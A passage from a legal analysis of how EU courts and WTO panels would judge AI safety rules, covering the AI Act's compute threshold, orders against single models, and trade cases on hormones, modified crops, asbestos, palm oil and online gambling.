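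A legal challenge to the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would probably fail. The Parliament and the Council chose the figure, so the judges would look only for a manifest error. The figure is also provisional, like the limits on the fuel additive MMT. Recital 111 calls it an initial threshold, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The lack of an impact assessment would also matter less than it did in the fipronil case, where the Commission had imposed the restriction itself.

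The developer's case could improve over time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and under Recital 111 thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. Carey counted about 25 models above the threshold in 2025. If hundreds of unremarkable models exceeded it by 2030, a developer could plausibly argue that it no longer predicted much. A court might still prefer to annul only the rejection of that developer's arguments, which would settle the dispute and leave the threshold in place.

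### An order against one model

The Commission would need much better evidence to defend an order against a single model. Suppose independent experts test whether a model on sale can break into a hardened network, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts with its safeguards off and in 3 of 50 with them on.

An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. The 6% rate comes from three successes in 50 attempts, which are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%, so the chance over 20 attempts could be from about 22% to 97%. Even a 22% chance should be enough to avoid the ban on acting against a purely hypothetical risk, and would probably support a "serious and substantiated concern" if the network resembled those of hospitals or power companies.

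The developer would look for something important that the experts had left out, such as human defenders who would notice the first few failed attacks. As in the titanium dioxide case, such an omission could be enough for a court to annul the order. If the Commission also imposed a fine, the court would have wider powers over it and could cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission would bear a heavier burden of proof than in the neonicotinoid case, where it only had to raise reasonable doubts. General-purpose models do not need approval before they go on sale, so a developer could argue that the Commission must establish its concern without a presumption in its favour. The presumption in Article 51 concerns only whether the systemic-risk duties apply.

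An order about biological weapons would be harder to defend. With access to a model's weights, evaluators can remove its safeguards and examine its answers, but they cannot tell whether a novice could follow those answers in a laboratory. The Commission would need a trial with people to test that, and the largest public trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

The Commission would also have to explain why it chose a particular measure. In the hacking example, it could ask the developer to block repeated attempts or limit the riskiest functions to vetted security firms. The Commission would have difficulty justifying an order to withdraw the model unless it had considered these options and had reasons to think they would fail.

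The Commission could use such orders to achieve the example rule's result one model at a time, but it would have to make a new case for each. It could not adopt the rule on its own. Article 51 lets it amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks, but the EU treaties do not allow it to change a law's essential elements this way. A general duty to withhold models until their developers prove that the safeguards work would almost certainly be an essential element, so the Parliament and the Council would have to add it to the Act.

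## WTO disputes over hormones, modified crops and asbestos

A developer that objects to an EU rule on AI has to go to court, but its government can also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the rule breaks a trade agreement. A panel, normally of three specialists, hears the complaint. Until the end of 2019, the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven. Several WTO agreements limit how governments may restrict imports on safety grounds, and they require different amounts of evidence. The EU cannot defend a breach of these agreements by citing the precautionary principle in its own treaties, because a government's own law does not excuse breaking a trade agreement.

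Most WTO case law on science comes from disputes under the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS), which covers rules against pests, diseases and harmful substances in food. AI rules would probably fall under other agreements, but the Appellate Body has applied parts of its SPS reasoning to those agreements too.

### What the SPS agreement requires

Under Article 2.2 of the WTO's SPS agreement, a government may apply a health measure only as far as necessary to protect life or health. It must base the measure on scientific principles and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 requires the government to base the measure on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". The government can use an assessment by another government or an international organisation.

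Article 5.7 provides an exemption, a term Lang (2008) takes from the Appellate Body. It allows a government to act provisionally under four conditions: the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, the government bases the measure on the information it has, it then looks for the missing information, and it reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Mercurio and Shao call this a cumulative four-step test because the government must meet all four conditions.

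### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the EU (then the European Communities, or EC) banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, challenged the ban at the WTO. The international food-standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, had adopted standards for five of the six. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban but rejected several demands that the panel that first heard the case had made of the EU.

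The panel had treated a risk of between zero and one in a million as too small to qualify. The Appellate Body held that the agreement sets no minimum size of risk. For food, a risk assessment evaluates the "potential" for harm, which means possibility rather than probability. But the risk must be ascertainable. Science can never prove that a substance is harmless, and a government cannot base a ban on that theoretical doubt alone. The EU courts exclude purely hypothetical risks for much the same reason.

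A government may also rely on a minority of scientists if they are "qualified and respected". Its measure must be rationally related to the risk assessment, and a dissenting scientific view can establish that relationship, especially when the danger is life-threatening. The EU lost because nothing it submitted reasonably supported a ban.

| What the EU relied on | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
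| Reports on hormone residues in meat | They concluded that five of the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly |
| Studies of hormones and cancer | They showed a general risk but had not examined residues in meat |
| One expert's estimate of the cancer risk | He had not derived it from his own research on residues |
| The danger that farmers would misuse hormones | Nobody had assessed it properly |
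| Material on hormones related to the sixth, MGA | It did not show what MGA residues do to people |

The expert, Dr Lucier, was one of the panel's own advisers. He told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women in America and Europe would get breast cancer, and he estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle properly treated with hormones. The Appellate Body applied that rate to the EU's whole population of 371 million and calculated that up to 371 people might get cancer. Lucier had spoken only of women, so the figure should have been about half as large.

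The Appellate Body objected that Lucier had not studied hormone residues in meat, while the reports that had studied them found no danger. It did not reject his estimate for being too small. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe would face the same objection, since most are also experts' judgments rather than results of research on a particular model. But unlike Lucier's estimate, they are not contradicted by a body of specific studies.

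The ruling on misuse is more helpful to an AI regulator. The panel had refused to consider that farmers might give the wrong doses, because it saw this as a problem of enforcement, not science. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the agreement covers danger "in human societies as they actually exist". The EU could have counted misuse, but it submitted no assessment of how often misuse happened or what harm it did. The one systematic study offered only a theoretical framework.

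The outcome for MGA is harder to defend. The United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment of it because the material they knew of was confidential. The EU therefore lost on the hormone the public knew least about. It could have tried to justify a provisional ban under Article 5.7 but chose not to.

In the hormones dispute, the European Communities argued that precaution had become a general rule of international law. The Appellate Body considered it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide whether it had. It accepted that Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement reflects the precautionary principle, and that panels should remember how cautiously responsible governments act when harm may be irreversible. But it held that the principle could not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment.

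The complaining government must first present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win if the defending government offers no answer. The defending government does not have to respond until then. In the hormones dispute, the panel wrongly put the burden of proof on the EU from the start because its ban was stricter than the international standard. The ban still failed, because the Appellate Body found that the United States and Canada had made their case anyway.

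### New evidence and provisional bans

The EU kept the ban, and in July 1999 the United States put duties of 100% on selected European products, according to *米国－ＥＣホルモンケースに係る対抗措置の継続*, a Japanese case note by 中川 (2008). Canada followed in August. The EU meanwhile commissioned 17 studies, and in 2003 it made the ban on one hormone, oestradiol, permanent and the ban on the other five provisional. It then brought its own complaint, arguing that it now complied and that the duties should end.

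The second panel consulted six scientists and generally sided with the majority or with whoever had argued best. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this method. It held that a panel should identify the science behind the measure, check that it comes from a respected source and meets the standards of its field, and ask whether the government's reasoning is coherent and supports the measure. The panel should not decide whether the risk assessment is correct.

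The EU assumed that oestradiol has no safe dose, while the United States and Canada assumed that it has one and that residues in meat stayed below it. Dr Cogliano, one of the scientists, told the panel that the evidence had not settled the question. The EU could lose under the panel's method because most of the experts preferred the American and Canadian assumption, but it could win under the Appellate Body's method if reputable science supported its own.

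The other question was when new research makes existing evidence insufficient, so that a government may rely on Article 5.7. The panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called basic knowledge into question, which the Appellate Body considered too strict. It held that new evidence from a qualified source must cast doubt on whether the existing research still allows an objective assessment of the risk. This requires more than minor advances but less than a scientific revolution. Canada gave the example of data showing harm at lower doses than previously found.

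An existing international assessment is evidence that enough is known, but it is not conclusive. A government that relies on Article 5.7 should also be able to name the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them, though it does not have to promise results. This approach would often suit frontier AI, because last year's tests can be a poor guide to the danger from a new model, and a regulator can usually name the tests it lacks.

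The Appellate Body also criticised the panel for consulting two scientists who had worked on the international assessments the EU was disputing. A panel on AI might have similar trouble finding independent experts, since many of the best qualified have worked for developers or helped write the rules.

The Appellate Body did not decide whether the new ban complied with the agreement, so the duties could stay. The two sides settled in 2009, when the EU agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle and the United States agreed to reduce its duties. The EU still bans the hormones.

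### Apples and modified crops

Scientific uncertainty alone does not entitle a country to the Article 5.7 exemption. Japan admitted American apples only from orchards that were free of fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, had a 500-metre buffer zone and were inspected three times a year. In *Japan–Apples* (2003), the experts advised that ripe, healthy apples were very unlikely to spread the disease. Japan answered that some uncertainty remained. The Appellate Body held that evidence is "insufficient" only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, in quantitative or qualitative terms. Scientists had studied fire blight for about 200 years, so Japan could not use the exemption.

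Japan's remaining uncertainty concerned a well-studied question. If nobody can reliably estimate the probability or size of a harm, as with many AI risks, the evidence is more likely to be insufficient in the Appellate Body's sense. The evidence could also be sufficient for one part of a rule but not another. For example, researchers have tested models' hacking ability extensively, but they know little about how many people would use a model to make a biological weapon.

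Japan's own risk assessment also failed, because it covered every way the disease might arrive without separately estimating the chance that apples would carry it. For pests and plant diseases, the agreement requires an assessment of the *likelihood* of spread, a stricter standard than the assessment of "potential" for harm it requires for food.

In *EC–Biotech* (2006), the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delay in approving genetically modified crops, as well as bans by six member states on crops the EU had already approved. The EU approved no genetically modified crops from June 1999 to August 2003, partly because several member states wanted new labelling rules first.

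The panel held that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedure. Incomplete science did not excuse the delay, because the EU could have refused an application, attached conditions or adopted a provisional measure. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval.

The panel ruled against the national bans in a report that nobody appealed. The EU's scientific committees had already assessed the crops and found no reason for concern, so the panel considered the scientific evidence sufficient, which made Article 5.7 unavailable. It found that the governments' own documents did not amount to risk assessments that supported a ban. Like the Appellate Body in 1998, the panel declined to decide whether precaution is a principle of general international law, noting that the legal debate continued and that no international court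 had settled it.

### Why AI rules would probably fall elsewhere

The SPS agreement covers measures that protect people, animals or plants against pests, against diseases that animals or plants carry, or against harmful substances and organisms in food. It does not cover measures against cyber-attacks, and it covers measures against a virus engineered to spread between people only if animals or food carry the virus.

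A complaining government might argue that a rule against attacks on crops or livestock is an SPS measure, because the definition depends on a measure's purpose and the *EC–Biotech* panel read it broadly. This argument would cover only a small part of the example rule, but that part would be the hardest to defend, because the regulator would need a risk assessment specific to the models it restricted. Tests of models without safeguards resemble the general studies of hormones and cancer, which were relevant but not specific enough.

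Outside the SPS agreement, the main candidate for governing AI rules is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers compulsory product requirements but applies only to goods. A robot containing a model is a good, while paid access to a model over the internet looks like a service. WTO members have never agreed on how to classify downloaded software, such as a model's weights. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a World Trade Institute working paper, describes AI as embedded in both goods and services and discusses the legal problems of applying the TBT agreement to it.

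A defending government could therefore argue that the TBT agreement does not cover models that customers use online. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) found that governments had occasionally made this kind of objection. South Korea, for example, once argued that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under the services agreement. Governments seem to have stopped making the objection in more recent discussions, including those on the EU's AI Act. A panel would not have to follow that practice. It might also apply both agreements, since a single measure can affect trade in goods and in services.

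### Asbestos and the health exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers all trade in goods. Article XX(b) excuses measures that would otherwise break GATT rules if they are "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), Canada, a major asbestos exporter, challenged France's ban on asbestos. It argued that workers could handle asbestos-cement products safely with precautions, and that France had not measured the risk from those products.

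The Appellate Body upheld France's asbestos ban. France did not have to quantify the risk, because a government may assess a danger qualitatively. France could also rely in good faith on respected scientists who held a minority view, so a panel need not decide which side has the greater weight of evidence. American agencies have a harder task under the preponderance standard.

Canada's proposed alternative, "controlled use", failed because France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos diseases altogether, and safe handling had not proved reliable enough to do that, particularly among builders and people repairing their own homes. Canada also argued that the substitutes might be dangerous, but the Appellate Body answered that a government may ban a very risky product while allowing a less risky one. The American court that struck down the EPA's asbestos ban had required much more evidence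 about substitutes.

This ruling would help a regulator defend an AI rule against the objection that nobody can quantify the danger. But everyone in the case accepted that asbestos causes cancer, so the only uncertainty was how much harm particular uses would do. The exception also covers only risks to life and health, so it would not apply to a cyber-attack that only steals money.

### TBT Article 2.2 and palm oil

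Article 2.2 of the TBT agreement covers a wider range of objectives, including health, safety and national security, and its list is not exhaustive. A technical regulation may restrict trade no more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, considering the harm that could follow if the objective were not met. Governments are to consider the available scientific and technical information, but they do not have to carry out a formal risk assessment.

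A panel considers how much the measure contributes to its objective, how far it restricts trade, and how likely and serious the harm would be without it. It then usually compares the measure with alternatives that the complaining government proposes. An alternative counts against the measure only if it is reasonably available, restricts trade less and makes an equivalent contribution. In the Appellate Body's last report, from June 2020, Honduras and the Dominican Republic failed this test when they challenged Australia's plain packaging for tobacco (Third World Network).

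The two agreements divide the burden of proof differently. Suresh (2023), in *Re-calibrating the Standard of Review of Scientific Evidence in WTO Dispute Settlement*, explains that Article XX is a justification, while the TBT and SPS agreements impose positive obligations. In practice, a government that relies on Article XX has to prove that its measure qualifies, whereas under Article 2.2 the complaining government has to prove a breach.

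Two recent disputes tested a rule that relied on uncertain estimates. The EU counts biofuels towards its renewable energy targets, but in 2018 it decided to limit and phase out those with a high risk of "indirect land-use change". If a plantation starts to sell its palm oil for fuel, somebody else may clear a forest to replace the lost food. Nobody can trace that clearing to a particular batch of fuel, so regulators have to estimate the effect from global data.

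The EU's formula adds the share of a crop's expansion that replaced forest to 2.6 times the share on peatland, then divides the total by a factor for the crop's productivity. For palm oil, the result was (45% + 2.6 × 23%) ÷ 2.5, or about 42%, well above the limit of 10%. Soy scored 8%. Malaysia and Indonesia, the largest producers of palm oil, complained that the rule discriminated against them.

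Both panels accepted the basic policy. In Malaysia's case, the panel considered the cap and phase-out valid but found that flaws in their design and implementation had caused arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination (FAO, 2024). In Indonesia's case, the panel thought the EU's reasons for calling palm oil high-risk were reasonable (Biofuels Digest's *WTO largely supports EU in dispute panel with Indonesia over palm oil*, 2025). But the EU broke Article 2.1, the TBT rule against discrimination, partly by failing to review its data in time (Palm Oil Magazine's *WTO Supports Indonesia*, 2025).

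Both sides claimed to have won. Indonesia Business Post's *Indonesia wins at WTO, EU must “adjust Palm Oil policy* (2025) reported a victory, while the EU, in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025* (2025), welcomed confirmation that its framework was lawful "provided certain changes are made". The ruling on outdated data may matter most for AI, because the compute threshold and test scores in an AI rule describe models that change within months, while the palm oil figures described plantations that change over years.

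### Services and security

If a model is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Its rules on market access and equal treatment bind a government only in sectors it has agreed to open, and the EU and the United States have made broad commitments on computer services. The agreement has its own exception for life and health. It also has an exception for measures necessary to maintain public order, which applies only when there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

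In *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua challenged American laws against online betting. The Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero, which broke the United States' promise to open its market. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, but rejected the defence because the United States had not shown that it also stopped American companies from taking online bets on horse races. A government that blocked foreign AI models while allowing equally dangerous domestic ones would have the same problem.

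The security exceptions can excuse a measure without proof of how large the danger is. Under GATT Article XXI, a government may take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain situations, such as "war or other emergency in international relations". In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that it could decide for itself whether such an emergency existed. It found one in Russia's conflict with Ukraine, and required only that Russia's restrictions be plausibly connected to it. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no such emergency. The United States replied that a panel has no authority to review its security decisions.

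A general fear that criminals might misuse a model would probably not count as an emergency between states. The argument would be stronger if a government acted against models from a country with which it was in serious conflict. The example rule applies to models from every country, so it looks like ordinary safety regulation.

### Objections to the AI Act

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on an AI safety law. Governments have complained about such laws in the WTO's committees, where they can question a measure, often before it takes effect, without having to prove anything. Lachmann counted 886 trade concerns raised in the TBT committee by late 2025. Only 11 of the 57 disputes involving the TBT agreement had produced rulings on it, and governments had also raised the subjects of all 11 in the committee.

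China raised eight objections to the EU's proposed AI Act, including that its definition of AI was too broad. The EU replied that the definition overlapped with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. China later dropped the objection, but the final definition was still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its law without accepting much advice. Azevedo (2025) also uses the AI Act as a case study, examining how the TBT agreement's rules on notification and international standards could reduce conflicts between national AI laws. China's experience suggests that these rules do more to inform other governments than to change a law the EU considers important.

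China raised 14 of the 16 digital concerns about EU measures in Lachmann's count, and the United States raised the other two. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, May 2026) reports that China has since criticised a draft law that would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity concerns. WTO members also discussed two draft EU acts in the council for services, according to Third World Network. A government that raises a concern puts its objection on record and can reassure its own companies, even if it never intends to start a dispute.

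### Rulings without an Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and it has had fewer since December 2019 because the United States, which accused it of exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments. Governments can still bring complaints and panels can still rule on them, but a losing government can now appeal even though nobody can hear the case, which lawyers call appealing "into the void". The WTO cannot formally adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so the winner has no binding ruling and no authority to retaliate.

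Some governments have agreed to send appeals to arbitration instead. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* reports that 26 were taking part at the end of 2023, including the EU and China but not the United States. If China successfully challenged an EU rule on AI, the EU could appeal only to the arbitrators and would have to accept their decision or face retaliation. If the United States won the same case, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. The United States could do the same if it lost a case about an American rule.

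A losing government does not always use this tactic. WTO members adopted the palm oil report in February 2025, according to Indonesia Business Post. Even a binding ruling may not remove a measure. The EU kept its hormone ban and accepted years of duties on its exports. A rich government that loses would probably face a trade penalty or negotiate a concession, which it might consider acceptable for preventing a catastrophe.

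A powerful government can also bypass the WTO. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Such a threat requires no panel ruling or evidence about risk, and the EU might take it more seriously than a WTO complaint that an appeal could leave unresolved.

### The example rule under Article 2.2

Article 2.2 is the test most likely to apply, because governments already treat the AI Act as a matter for the TBT committee. Suppose the EU adopted the example rule and China complained on behalf of a developer. The rule is compulsory, applies to an identifiable group of models, and specifies a characteristic they must have, either a score below the set level or safeguards that work. In *EC–Asbestos* the Appellate Body treated a ban on products containing asbestos as a technical regulation for a similar reason.

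China would have difficulty challenging the rule's aim, because preventing mass casualties and attacks on hospitals or power stations clearly concerns health and safety. The EU would not have to show a minimum level of risk or prove that harm was more likely than not. The hacking tests and the Hugging Face break-in would support its case on cyber risks. The evidence on biological risks is weaker, but the EU could rely on qualified scientists who considered the danger serious, even if others pointed to the laboratory trial that found no significant help for novices. A panel would probably give less weight to an expert's unsupported estimate, as the Appellate Body did with Lucier's.

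The dispute would therefore depend on whether a less strict measure could protect the public as well. China would probably propose release to vetted customers. Suppose unrestricted release of a model would enable 100 serious attacks a year. Withholding the model would prevent 80 of them, because some attackers would switch to another model. Vetted release would prevent 76 and let most honest customers use the model. The Appellate Body has allowed some margin in this comparison, so a panel might treat 76 and 80 as equivalent and find the duty to withhold unnecessarily strict. If vetted release prevented only 40 attacks, the alternative would fail.

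In reality nobody can calculate these numbers with much confidence, which would hurt China's case more than the EU's because China would have to show that its alternative worked about as well. The result might also depend on how the developer distributes its model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check customers and cut off those who misuse it. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot control who uses them, so vetted release would be no more dependable than "controlled use" was for asbestos.

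China would have a better chance under Article 2.1 if the rule affected mostly foreign developers. In *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the United States had banned clove cigarettes, which came mainly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which American companies made. It lost because both flavours attract young smokers. Suppose a European model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations scored as high on the hacking test as a Chinese model trained with 2 × 10^26. The rule would cover only the Chinese model, although the danger might be the same. The EU could answer that regulators need a simple first filter, but it would be safer to cover any model that reached the score and to review both thresholds regularly.

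The duty to test must also meet Article 5 of the TBT agreement, which requires authorities to test as quickly as possible and no more strictly than necessary to give adequate confidence that a product complies. An outside test of a few weeks should satisfy this. If the EU approved only one evaluator and foreign developers waited a year for a result, China could bring a complaint much like the one over modified crops, and could win without disputing that the models were dangerous.
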